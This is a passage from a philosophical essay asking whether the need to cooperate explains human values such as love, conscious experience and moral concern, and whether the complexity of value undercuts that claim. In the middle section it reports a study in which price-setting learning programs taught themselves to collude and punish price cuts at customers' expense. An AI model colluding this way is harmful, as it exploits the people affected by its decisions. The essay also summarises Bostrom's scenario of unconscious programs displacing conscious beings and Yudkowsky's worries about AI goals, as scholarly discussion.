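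Niko Kolodny, in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), also relies on shared history. He thinks that to love someone is to value one's relationship with them for its own sake, and to see it as a reason to care about them. The copy was not there when Maya and Daniel brought up their children, even if he seems to remember it. Kolodny's account fits love between spouses, siblings and old friends. It fits less well when a man loves a colleague for years without telling her, because they have hardly any relationship for him to value. Nozick can say that the man wants to form a "we" with her, but that doesn't explain why he wants it with her and nobody else.

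David Velleman's "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999) can explain unrequited love better. Following Kant, he holds that every person has a worth that makes it wrong to treat them as interchangeable. Loving someone means becoming vividly aware of this worth in a way that lowers our emotional defences. We love only a few people because only some people's looks and manner make us aware of it. This explains why Maya should not treat Daniel as replaceable. But his copy is presumably also a person, and has the same manner, so it is hard to see why she should miss the original.

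In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Harry Frankfurt argues that love doesn't have to be a response to something valuable. He says people often value someone because they love them, and a father's love for his children doesn't come from noticing that they are better than other people's. For Frankfurt, loving someone means caring about that person's good for its own sake and being unable to stop at will. This describes parents very well, and it allows Maya to love Daniel and not the copy even if they have the same qualities. But if love doesn't have to be based on anything about the person, it is harder to explain why a friend might reasonably tell Maya that a man who beats her doesn't deserve her love.

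Nozick and Kolodny best explain why people would not accept a duplicate of the person they love. Their accounts also give cooperation the largest role, because couples who share a home and make decisions together are cooperating. But cooperation is not enough to make someone irreplaceable. Two dentists may run a practice together for thirty years, making every decision jointly, and one may still be happy to sell her half to an equally good dentist.

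### One thought too many

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would want to show that morality permits him to save her. Williams replied that the man has "one thought too many" if he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

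The best answer from those who think everyone's interests count equally separates a person's motive from the justification for having it. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that someone who wants the world to go as well as possible need not think about that aim whenever he acts. The world probably goes better if people have deep attachments, so he has good reason to be a husband who dives in to save his wife without a second thought. He would try to change only if he came to believe that being this kind of person did more harm than good.

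This answers the complaint about the man's motive, but it makes his attachment depend on whether such attachments have good effects. If less devoted husbands saved more lives overall, he would have a reason to become less devoted. Williams thought that our deepest attachments are part of what makes us want to go on living, so we can't treat them as something to keep only while doing so produces the most good overall.

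Frank's theory doesn't require the husband to have an extra thought either. Love like his may have evolved because it made men reliable partners, but he need not think about his reliability when he saves his wife.

### My child and yours

Suppose a clinic has one dose of medicine, and two children need it. Amina wants her son Idris to have it, and Clara wants it for her daughter Rosa. Both mothers would say they value "my own child", but they want different things. If each just wanted one of the children to recover, no matter which, they could toss a coin and both be satisfied.

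Philosophers call values like this agent-relative, because a full description of what the person wants has to refer to that person. Two people who want less suffering in the world want the same thing, but two parents who each want the best for their own child want different things, however similar their feelings are. In Oesterheld's weighted sum of different parties' values, the mothers would need separate terms, one for Idris and one for Rosa.

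So even if every cooperating species came to love its own children, their values would converge only in form, since each species would love different children. For Amina to want what Clara wants, she would have to care about Rosa as Clara does. Cooperation doesn't require this, because the mothers can look after each other's children on alternate evenings, each doing it for the sake of her own child.

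### What commitment leaves open

A defender of the commitment theory can say that it predicts what the duplicate case shows. If Maya were always ready to leave Daniel for a slightly better man, he could never rely on her, and neither would risk much for the other. Love makes a partner secure only if it attaches to the person rather than to qualities that someone else might have. This reply explains the form of love better than a simple theory of exchanging favours could.

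The need for commitment doesn't explain why Maya loves Daniel in particular. If she had sat next to Omar on her first day at university, she might have married him, and they might have been just as committed to each other. Tooby and Cosmides's idea that an arbitrary decision can start a deep friendship helps explain how this could happen, but it also implies that the need for commitment doesn't determine whom people choose.

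The theory also gives little reason to expect that all cooperators would love. Beings that could enforce a promise to nurse a partner through a long illness might not need love to guarantee it.

The theory also doesn't settle whether love is worth having once the partnership is no longer useful. Suppose Daniel develops dementia and after some years no longer recognises Maya, who still visits him every afternoon. Frank can explain why she doesn't leave. A feeling that vanished as soon as staying became hard would not have reassured Daniel when they were young. But this explanation makes her visits look like an obligation left over from a bargain that no longer benefits her. Maya may think being with him is one of the best things she does. Someone else might accept everything Frank says about the origin of love and still think she should stop going.

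### Giving the job to a brother

Love also makes some kinds of cooperation harder. Suppose a council official pays his brother £120,000 to repair a bridge when a stranger would have done it equally well for £100,000. The brother gains £20,000, and the town's 10,000 taxpayers lose £2 each. Few people would go to court over £2. But if the council awards 200 contracts this way, each taxpayer loses £400, and builders without relatives on the council stop bidding.

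An attachment that makes two people reliable partners to each other can make them worse partners for everyone else. The official may take no money himself and want only to help his brother, whose business is failing. Tooby and Cosmides describe a similar conflict among friends, who may try to keep their place in someone's life by driving away anyone who could replace them.

Societies deal with this by limiting where people may act on their attachments. The official may lend his own savings to his brother, but he must leave the room when the council discusses the bridge. The need to cooperate explains this rule well, but a town would hardly need the rule if its officials cared no more about their brothers than about any other builder.

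## Can agents cooperate without being conscious?

Love helps people rely on each other, but two machines might rely on each other without feeling anything. A creature or system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be it, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 phrase. A person tasting coffee has an experience of this kind, while the cup presumably has none. Cooperation might require phenomenal consciousness, only give conscious creatures an advantage, or do neither. If cooperation is possible without consciousness, other cooperators might keep every promise and still lack the experiences that many people value most.

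### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom described how competition could produce a rich economy in which nobody enjoys anything. He supposed that people can run their minds as computer programs. Someone living this way could pay specialised programs to do her arithmetic, put her thoughts into words and manage her affairs. People who kept doing these things themselves might enjoy it, but they would get less done and gradually lose out. Eventually, the economy might consist entirely of specialised programs that trade with one another, and perhaps none of them would be conscious.

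Each step in this story can be a voluntary trade that benefits both sides. Cooperation therefore doesn't protect conscious beings in the story, and may speed up their replacement.

A population that falls behind need not die out, though. Suppose two populations start out equally rich. One feels nothing and grows 3 percent richer each year, while the other spends something on enjoying life and grows 2 percent richer. After 500 years, the unfeeling population would own more than 99 percent of everything, but the other would still be about 20,000 times richer than when it started. It would be in danger if its rivals could take what it had or if resources ran short, which could happen quickly among minds that can copy themselves.

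The story also assumes that unconscious programs would do the work at least as well as conscious ones. Bostrom presents this as a possibility and allows that minds roughly like ours may be an efficient way of combining abilities.

Even if consciousness survived, there might be little to enjoy. Bostrom also imagines conscious workers who spend all their time on repetitive tasks because humour, games, art and dancing no longer help anyone compete. These activities might survive as credible signals, since inventing a good joke takes intelligence, but, as with music, agents might find easier ways to prove their qualities. A landlord, for example, would rather see a tenant's bank statements than hear her play the violin. Even displays that work as signals need not be worth having, since people can also show off by wasting money or picking fights.

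In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an advanced society without conscious beings as one of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit". He thought preventing such outcomes might require worldwide coordination.

### Cells and proofs

The cells of an oak tree cooperate more closely than any group of villagers. Leaf cells make sugar for the roots, root cells take up water for the leaves, and the leaf cells die in the autumn. Kin selection explains why. Nearly all the cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so their relatedness, *r*, is about 1. Hamilton's condition, *rb* > *c*, then becomes *b* > *c*, and a gene that makes leaf cells help the roots can spread whenever the help benefits the roots more than it harms the leaf cells.

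Animal bodies also police their cells. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that don't. Cancer develops when a line of cells escapes these controls and multiplies, harming the body.

A skin cell doesn't have to feel anything to cooperate with other cells. Cooperating cells can make up a conscious being, as ours do, but they also make up oaks, which few people think feel anything. However, cells mostly cooperate with close relatives, so we can learn little from them about deals between strangers.

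*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies computer programs that play the game only once, after each has read the other's code. Neither program can retaliate later, so any cooperation between them can't depend on repeated play.

A very simple program of this kind cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what the opponent will do. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation has to contain another one, and neither program ever finishes.

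Barasz and colleagues' solution is a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, though it might seem equally possible that neither would find a proof and both would defect.

1. Let *A* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *A* had a proof, each program would have its proof that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, so *A* would be true.
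3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so ordinary arithmetic can prove it.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if arithmetic can prove that "if *A* has a proof, then *A* is true", it can also prove *A*.
5. So *A* has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

With Axelrod's points, two programs that cooperate get 3 each, instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough.

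FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against the unconditional cooperator, and so gets 5 points from it instead of 3. Programs like this can cooperate reliably without any sympathy for agents that never retaliate. They decide what to do by searching through a list of proofs, and few people would suppose that this involves conscious experience.

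### Programs that learn to cooperate

Someone designed FairBot to cooperate, but programs can also learn to do it by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program kept a table with an estimate of the firm's future profit for every combination of recent prices and possible next price.

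The programs updated these estimates as they ran. Suppose the entry for a price is 50, and the program charges that price, earns 4, and reaches a situation where its best entry is 52. If it counts later profit at 95 percent of its value, the new estimate is 4 + 0.95 × 52, or 53.4. A program that moves a tenth of the way towards the new estimate would raise the entry to 50.34. Each program also occasionally tried a random price.

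After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically charged much more than firms would in ordinary competition, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then prices gradually rose again. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial.

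The punishments help show that the programs had learned to cooperate, because high prices alone could be a mistake. Other researchers had found high prices even among programs with no memory, which could not have punished anyone for a price cut. Calvano and colleagues' programs had learned the same kind of strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although they used it at their customers' expense. In Millidge's account, anger leads people to punish cheats, but these programs punished price cuts by following entries in a table.

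Language models are harder to judge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five games and was not told about the larger group. With three of the four language models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

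A simple habit explains much of this. In one test with two letters, agents that had matched their first partner kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time, and agents that hadn't matched switched 97.3 percent of the time. Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. Any letter would have worked equally well for matching, so the difference must have come from how the models responded to their memories of earlier games.

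The naming game is much easier than the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody gains by failing to match. It therefore doesn't show whether the agents would still cooperate if they could gain by cheating.

Researchers disagree about whether language models are conscious, partly because they disagree about what consciousness requires. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) compares several views. On one view, a conscious system must model its own attention; on another, it must represent its own mental states. Some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious. What a language model says about its feelings doesn't show whether it is conscious, since it learned to write from people, who often describe their feelings. The pricing programs are therefore better evidence than language models that cooperation doesn't require consciousness.

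### Did consciousness evolve for social life?

Consciousness may still be how animals like us came to cooperate. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has argued since the 1970s that consciousness helps people understand one another. A woman who has been jealous can guess what a jealous colleague will do by remembering how it felt.

The psychologist Chris Frith emphasises that people can tell each other about their experiences. In a 2010 experiment, Bahador Bahrami, Frith and others asked pairs of people to spot a faint visual target and to discuss their answers when they disagreed. Pairs whose members saw about equally well did better together than the better member did alone. The researchers explained this by supposing that the two could tell each other how sure they were. If their sensitivities to the target are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the pair's sensitivity in this model is

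(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

Two people with a sensitivity of 1 each would reach about 1.4 together. But if one of them had a sensitivity of only 0.3, the pair would reach about 0.9, which is worse than the better observer would do alone.

Both theories describe abilities that help people cooperate, but it isn't clear that these abilities depend on feeling anything. A weather program can forecast rain with 70 percent confidence, and two such programs could combine their forecasts.

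### A model of one's own attention

The brain keeps a simplified model of the body's position, which helps it control movement. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, it also keeps a simplified model of its own attention. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that, in this theory, the model of attention both helps the brain control attention and supplies the information behind claims such as "I am aware of the apple". Graziano thinks people also use the same machinery to track what others are attending to.

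Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested the social part of the theory in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* by training artificial neural network agents to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. Agents with an attention schema did best, but the advantage was slight, and the researchers called their results preliminary.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) found larger effects in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained some networks to predict their own attention. Other networks then classified records of a network's attention as genuine or scrambled, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

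| | Judge with a schema | Judge without one |
|---|---|---|
| Records from a network with a schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Records from a network without one | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

A schema helped judges a little, but it mainly made a network easier for others to read. Farrell and colleagues think this is because a network that learns to predict itself also becomes more regular. The schema didn't significantly affect how well networks sorted ordinary pictures, so it wasn't a general improvement.

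They also had pairs of networks colour a picture together, with neither knowing which pixels the other would choose next. Ten newly coloured pixels earned 5 points if the networks' choices didn't overlap, but only about 1.9 if they overlapped on one pixel. Pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged 2.04 points, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without a schema 1.76. In mixed pairs, it was the network without a schema that learned to colour more and more pixels, apparently because it could predict its partner.

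A self-model can help agents cooperate, but pairs in which neither agent had one still earned 86 percent as much as pairs in which both did. Farrell and colleagues add that being easy to predict is probably a disadvantage in competition.

Whether these networks had even a trace of consciousness depends on what consciousness is. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classifies Graziano's theory as illusionist, meaning that it tries to explain why people believe they have mysterious inner feelings without assuming that such feelings exist. Illusionists could say that a system with the right self-model has all the consciousness there is to have. In that case, cooperation would give some support to consciousness, at least among agents that need to predict one another.

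This won't satisfy people who think there is more to feeling. Suppose a warehouse robot tracks its position and battery level and sends both to the other robots. This self-model helps the robots work together better, but hardly anyone thinks the robot feels tired when its battery is low. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* likewise warns that explaining why a model of attention would help control attention does not yet explain consciousness.

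### Inner life as a secret handshake

In *Why Are We Conscious?*, the economists Bidner and Francois (2025) accept that an experience does nothing to help a person deal with the situation that produced it. They think it is valuable because it helps people find good partners. An honest woman can describe what it is like to be tempted to cheat, because she has felt it. A cheat who wants to pass for honest has to learn what to say, and the richer honest people's inner lives are, the more he has to learn.

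Axelrod's points show how this works. Let *p* be the share of genuine cooperators among the people who seem to be cooperators, and let *m* be what it costs a cheat to learn the part. People who seem to be cooperators pair up at random, so a genuine one can expect 3*p* points. A cheat among them can expect

5*p* + (1 − *p*) − *m*.

The share of cooperators, *p*, falls when cheats do better than cooperators and rises when they do worse. The two do equally well when *p* is *m* − 1, where *m* is the number of points lost by faking, and both then average 3(*m* − 1) points. But cheats can also stop pretending and pair up with one another for 1 point each. If *m* is less than about 1.33, that is more than 3(*m* − 1), so the cooperators die out. Unconscious agents in this model can't tell cooperators from cheats, so their cooperators die out too and everyone gets 1 point.

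| Cost of faking (*m*) | Genuine share of apparent cooperators | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | None (cooperators die out) | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 3.0 |

Consciousness also uses energy. If even the simplest kind uses 0.3 points, conscious agents have an advantage only when faking uses more than about 1.43. If faking the simplest inner life already uses 2 points or more, the cheats die out, and a richer inner life would bring no further benefit. So even in this model, a rich inner life evolves only under fairly special conditions. Bidner and Francois acknowledge that cooperation between unrelated individuals doesn't prove that those individuals are conscious, because other mechanisms can sustain it.

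They do think consciousness could not evolve without such cooperation. Octopuses are hard to reconcile with this view, since they live mostly alone and many biologists believe they can feel pain.

A more basic problem is that the calculation would give the same result if nobody felt anything. The model represents an inner life as a set of labels attached to brain states. For the signal to work, the labels must be private, differ between cooperators and cheats, and be hard for a cheat to learn. An unconscious creature could have such labels and report them.

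Bidner and Francois object to other theories on similar grounds, because one can always imagine the same useful function without any experience. They try to avoid this objection by asking what experiences would have to be like to serve as labels that help cooperators find each other. Their approach may explain why our inner lives are private and why honest people's experiences differ from dishonest people's, but it assumes that the labels are felt.

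Their explanation depends on people's inner lives being private. If people could see one another's inner lives directly, they would have no need to describe them, and natural selection would remove consciousness because it takes resources to maintain. FairBot and PrudentBot already read their opponents' code. A language model can produce a convincing description of guilt with almost no extra computation, so such descriptions would not help tell honest machines from dishonest ones. Even if human consciousness began as a way of finding honest partners, machines that could inspect one another would have no use for it.

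## Why do people value conscious experience, and can cooperation account for it?

Even if machines can cooperate without feeling anything, most people would hate to become like them. People value conscious experience in several ways. Suppose a woman's father is in a coma. She hopes he will enjoy music again, so she cares whether his experiences are pleasant. She wants him to wake up even if the first few weeks will be uncomfortable, so she may also think it good that he has experiences at all. She also cares that he is the one who has them, so it would not console her if the stranger in the next bed woke up instead.

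We hardly need cooperation to explain why people want pleasant experiences. Pain keeps an animal away from fire whether it lives in a group or alone. In *The Value of Consciousness*, Uriah Kriegel imagines someone who still feels pain but no longer feels his pleasures, although they affect his behaviour as before. He would still laugh at his friends' jokes and ask for second helpings, so his friends would notice no difference, but his life would be much worse.

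### Is it good to be conscious at all?

In *Mortal Questions* (1979), Thomas Nagel argued that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". He concluded that life can be worth living even when the bad experiences outweigh the good ones.

In *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, Andrew Lee (2018) defends the opposing view that experience in itself is neither good nor bad. Consciousness is necessary for agony as well as for joy and love. People sometimes reason that it must be good because joy and love require it, but the same reasoning would make it bad because agony requires it. Lee imagines a philosopher in Hell, where life is only pain and fear, who might well conclude that unconscious beings are luckier.

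Lee also compares two worlds with one creature in each. In the first, the creature only ever experiences a slight brightness, and in the second, the creature is always in a dreamless sleep. Lee can't see why the first world would be better. He accepts that some people may prefer it, but many would also prefer a brightly lit world to a dark one without thinking that light is good in itself.

We can measure how much consciousness is worth by comparing it with pain. Let *v* be the value of being conscious for an hour and *p* the badness of the pain in that hour, so the hour is worth *v* − *p*. If *p* is 6 for dental surgery without anaesthetic and *v* is 8, being awake for the surgery would be better than being unconscious. Few people would accept that, even if the patient's whole life consisted of dental surgery. If *v* is only 0.01, the slightest pain outweighs it, and consciousness in itself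 is worth very little. Lee considers whether *v* might be larger for creatures that are more conscious, but it is unclear how anyone could measure that.

Kriegel thinks people value being conscious as such. Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that acts like a person but has no experiences. Suppose you must choose between becoming a zombie tonight and living a life with considerably more pain and frustration than pleasure. Kriegel expects most people to choose the unpleasant life, as long as the pain isn't overwhelming.

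He is probably right, but besides bare experience, the unpleasant life would still include memories, conversations and interesting thoughts, which Lee agrees may be worth having. A better test would be a choice between becoming a zombie and seeing only a slight brightness for fifty years, and probably few people would care much about the brightness.

Kriegel also describes an argument by the philosopher Charles Siewert. A god offers to fulfil most of your desires, such as your team winning and your book selling, if you agree to become a zombie and never experience anything again. This seems a terrible bargain, and it would hardly be worse if the god killed the zombie after a week and went on fulfilling your desires without it. The example suggests that nothing can be good for you unless you are conscious, which is different from saying that consciousness is itself one of the good things.

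In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025), Lee defends a similar distinction. He argues that consciousness makes something capable of being well or badly off, though he doubts that it makes anyone better off by itself. Similarly, opening a bank account doesn't make you richer, but you can't have a balance without one. We can sensibly ask whether a dog is better off than it was last year, but Lee notes that it is odd to ask whether you are doing better than McDonald's. It is less clear why consciousness should have this role. In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* (2022), Kriegel considers five explanations of why a zombie's life never seems good or bad for the zombie, and finds considerable problems with all of them.

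Cooperation doesn't explain why people would refuse the god's offer. A zombie could keep its promises, pay its taxes and look after its children as the original person did, so neighbours who only wanted a reliable partner would have no reason to object. Dread of losing consciousness might make people take more care to stay alive, which would benefit their groups, but it would also benefit an animal that lived alone, so cooperation isn't needed to explain it.

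### Vulcans

Some people think a being matters only if it can feel pleasure or pain. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers tests this view with imaginary beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act, but have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. They can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping their families, because they judge these things to be important.

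Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five of them to save one human. He supports these judgements by considering people with very faint feelings. Suppose most people's feelings range from −100 to 100, and one woman's range only from −1 to 1. If a life mattered in proportion to the strength of the person's feelings, hers would matter a hundredth as much as most people's, which Chalmers also finds monstrous. If her life matters as much as other lives, it is hard to see why it would stop mattering if she lost the little feeling she has.

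Most of us would think that even if a woman has only faint feelings, her plans and her interest in the world are part of what makes it wrong to kill her. One could argue that she still differs in kind from a Vulcan because she can suffer a little, but then the wrongness of killing her would depend entirely on feelings she barely notices.

A blog post, *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), separates the question of whether Vulcans matter from whether anything in their lives is good or bad for them. Perhaps nothing is, but that might itself be bad for them compared with the lives they could have had. In that case, we would have strong moral reasons to give them feelings if we could. Chalmers is less sure about simpler creatures, such as a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else.

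Vulcans would make good partners because they have goals to trade over and stay calm, so cooperation would give people a reason to protect most of them. But Chalmers thinks killing one would be just about as bad if it had no consequences for anyone else who matters, so his judgement doesn't depend on what Vulcans can do for others.

### Who gets protection?

An explanation based on cooperation implies that people protect those who can return help or retaliate, which leaves out many beings that can suffer. Suppose wild ponies drink from a farmer's spring, which gives water worth 10 points. The ponies can't stop her from taking all the water, so the fallbacks are 10 for her and 0 for them. Leaving them any water would make her worse off, so Nash's rule gives them nothing, however thirsty they are.

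Now suppose there are no ponies, and an unfeeling machine controls the only pump and needs water to cool its circuits. If the farmer and the machine can't agree, neither gets any water, so both fallbacks are 0. The product of their gains is *x*(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5. The machine gets half the water because it can switch off the pump.

Experience and bargaining power therefore pick out different beings.

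| | Has experiences | Probably has none |
|---|---|---|
| Has bargaining power | Most adults | A corporation; the machine at the pump |
| Has little or none | A newborn; a pony; some severely disabled people | A houseplant |

Cooperation can explain why people protect most babies. A baby's parents can retaliate on her behalf, and in twenty years she may be a useful neighbour. Neither reason applies to an orphaned newborn with a month to live. Healthy adults can support a rule protecting people disabled by accidents as insurance for themselves, but they can't support a rule protecting this baby for the same reason, because they will never be newborns again. Those who expect to have children might still support it for their children's sake. But a childless nurse of sixty who picks the baby up when she cries is probably thinking about the baby's distress.

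Relatives can also speak for a man who has been severely disabled since birth. But if his claim to protection depended on their bargaining power, a man with powerful relatives would have a stronger claim than one with no family. Most people think mistreating the man who has nobody to defend him is at least as bad.

Bargaining power may be a better predictor of how people behave than of what they think is right. Many societies have abandoned newborns they could not feed, and most people who say that animals matter still eat them. One commenter on Millidge's talk observes that competition produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that the way humans have treated other species "is not encouraging".

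In an online survey published in 2007 by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Their answers fell along two dimensions, experience (such as the capacity to feel hunger or pain) and agency (such as the capacity to plan and to control oneself). The more experience people attributed to a character, the more it would have upset them to harm it. Agency was more closely linked to whether the character would deserve punishment for causing a death. What would upset people isn't quite the same as what they think has moral standing, but a baby scored high on experience and low on agency, so their concern for babies didn't depend on what babies can do.

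Corporations, unlike babies, can make agreements and build reputations. Another commenter on Millidge's talk is glad that they can, but doesn't care about any corporation for its own sake, and thinks that "a world of corps only would be a dead one". Real corporations employ people, and a bankruptcy can ruin their lives. But if software ran a firm that nobody owned, worked for or bought from, its bankruptcy would hurt no one. A world full of such firms could have flourishing trade and good credit but nobody to benefit from them, much like Bostrom's uninhabited society.

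### Sympathy that reaches too far

A defender of the cooperative explanation could reply that sympathy evolved for children and partners, and now extends to anything that resembles them. An injured bird might trigger sympathy in the same way that a calorie-free sweetener triggers the pleasure people evolved to get from sugar. This plausibly explains where the feeling came from.

Even if people's concern for a bird originated in cooperation, it depends on whether the bird can feel. People who feel sorry for a bird need not have mistaken it for a cooperative partner. If we tell a woman nursing a bird that it can never repay her, she will probably say she already knew that. If we show her that it is a clockwork toy, she will stop worrying about its pain. She may still feel a pang when it cheeps, since people respond to faces and voices, but she won't think she owes it anything.

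Other cooperators would have such sympathy to extend only if they relied on it to cooperate. The pricing programs punished price cuts without relying on sympathy. A species that cooperated through contracts might instead extend its concern to anything that could sign one, so it might treat corporations fairly and ignore babies.

### Standing without experience

Other philosophers reject the idea that only conscious beings matter. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) that autonomy, roughly the capacity to govern oneself, can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. Desire might also give a being moral standing. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, some existing AI systems may well have moral standing if a simple kind of desire that doesn't require consciousness is enough (citing Simon Goldstein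 and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, 2023).

How plausible this is depends on what counts as a desire. Lee points out that, on a very permissive theory, even thermostats have desires. One could accept that theory and still say that only conscious beings benefit from getting what they want. Kriegel expects that if we knew a household robot felt nothing, we would feel no more obliged to respect it than to respect today's robot vacuum cleaners, even if it set its own goals.

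Chalmers is less certain. He would save one conscious human over five zombies. His intuitions are unclear when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, but in practice he would save the zombies in case they matter. If there are eight billion zombies, and a one in a thousand chance that each matters as much as a chicken, then saving them is worth as much, on average, as saving eight million chickens.

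If autonomy or desire is enough for moral standing, experience is not the only thing that matters, but it doesn't follow that standing comes from bargaining power. An agent that can make plans can often make deals too. But if someone locks it in a box where it can't help or harm anybody, it still has its plans without any bargaining power. On Mogensen's view, we could still wrong it.

### What do we owe a cooperative machine?

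In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how we should treat agents whose values differ from ours. Clippy is an imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips. Carlsmith thinks being nice includes giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips and stack them neatly in their gardens. Most of us would find the hobby strange and leave them alone.

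Carlsmith then asks whether we should show the same tolerance to a cooperative AI that may feel nothing. He is unusually open to saying yes. He doubts our current concept of consciousness is clear enough to settle such an important question. He also imagines aliens who care about "schmonsciousness", a property that requires a particular kind of introspection. They might examine human brains, find we lack it, and conclude they could treat us however they liked. We would want them to be more careful than that, so perhaps we should be more careful with AIs.

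The aliens are a good argument for caution but a weaker one for ignoring consciousness, because telling them that they were hurting us would give them a reason that an unfeeling machine could not truthfully give. A rule that protected every agent would also need a definition of an agent. Carlsmith tentatively suggests looking at how sophisticated an agent's thinking is, and whether it would have been a good partner in other circumstances. These criteria could cover the agent locked in a box, but they would not explain our concern for the dying orphan, who can feel pain but has no sophisticated thoughts.

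Carlsmith's other reason is that norms of tolerance arose partly to help agents with different values live together, and these norms can do so whether or not the agents are conscious. He limits this point to the parts of ethics that concern cooperation. We might owe honesty to a machine that feels nothing and still prefer a future with conscious beings in it. He accepts that a society could respect property and obey its laws after love, joy and even consciousness had disappeared, and he thinks such a future would be bleak.

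## Does the complexity of human value defeat the claim?

The society that Carlsmith finds bleak has kept some human values, such as respect for property, and lost others, such as love. According to the complexity-of-value thesis, we should expect such losses, because what humans value has many independent parts and cannot be compressed into one simple principle. Yudkowsky defended the thesis in *Value is Fragile* (2009) and *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He argued that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the minds that shape it inherit their goals in detail from humans. He would welcome a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings whose pleasures and alliances he could never understand, but he thinks it is very unlikely unless somebody who wants it works to create it.

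### Many parts and no core

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines teaching an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a convincing simulation. The teacher says that friends ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each new explanation from the teacher adds a requirement that the earlier ones didn't imply.

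Much the same happens if we start with cooperation. The cells of an oak tree cooperate, but we could exclude them by requiring that the partners not be close relatives. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs would still qualify. If we also require that nobody outside the deal loses by it, a pair of honest trading programs would still qualify. If we also require that the partners be conscious, they could still be miserable. None of these requirements follows from the idea of cooperation.

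Yudkowsky thinks that finding out facts, unlike human values, has a simple core, which is to prefer simple explanations and change your mind when the evidence changes. Our ancestors evolved to work out where the fruit was and who was plotting against them, and the same abilities later let people work out how the planets move. If cooperation were such a core for values, someone who knew everything about keeping bargains could work out from that what to love and what to find beautiful. But Nora couldn't work out even whether to like music from the theory of bargaining.

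As an argument against the cooperation claim, the thesis goes like this.

1. Human values have many independent parts.
2. The need to cooperate shapes only some of them.
3. So agents selected for cooperation need not have the others.
4. Losing even one of certain parts would destroy most of the worth of the whole.
5. So a world run by such agents might contain little of value, however well they cooperated.

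Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that psychologists and biologists could in principle settle. Step 4 is a value judgement. No experiment could show that a future without novelty is worthless, and someone could accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. But step 3 is enough to defeat the strongest claim about convergence, that any cooperators would come to value what we do. The last two steps concern how bad it would be if they didn't.

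### Complex things can evolve twice

Complexity by itself doesn't make a value rare. Eyes are complicated, yet octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, from ancestors that probably had little more than light-sensitive patches. If every cooperating species faced problems that only human-like values could solve, those values could be extremely complicated and still evolve in all of them. The argument therefore depends on step 2, and the length of Frankena's list isn't evidence for that step. The evidence comes from cases such as the Northern Aché, who share food without dancing together, and the pricing programs, which cooperate without feeling anything for each other.

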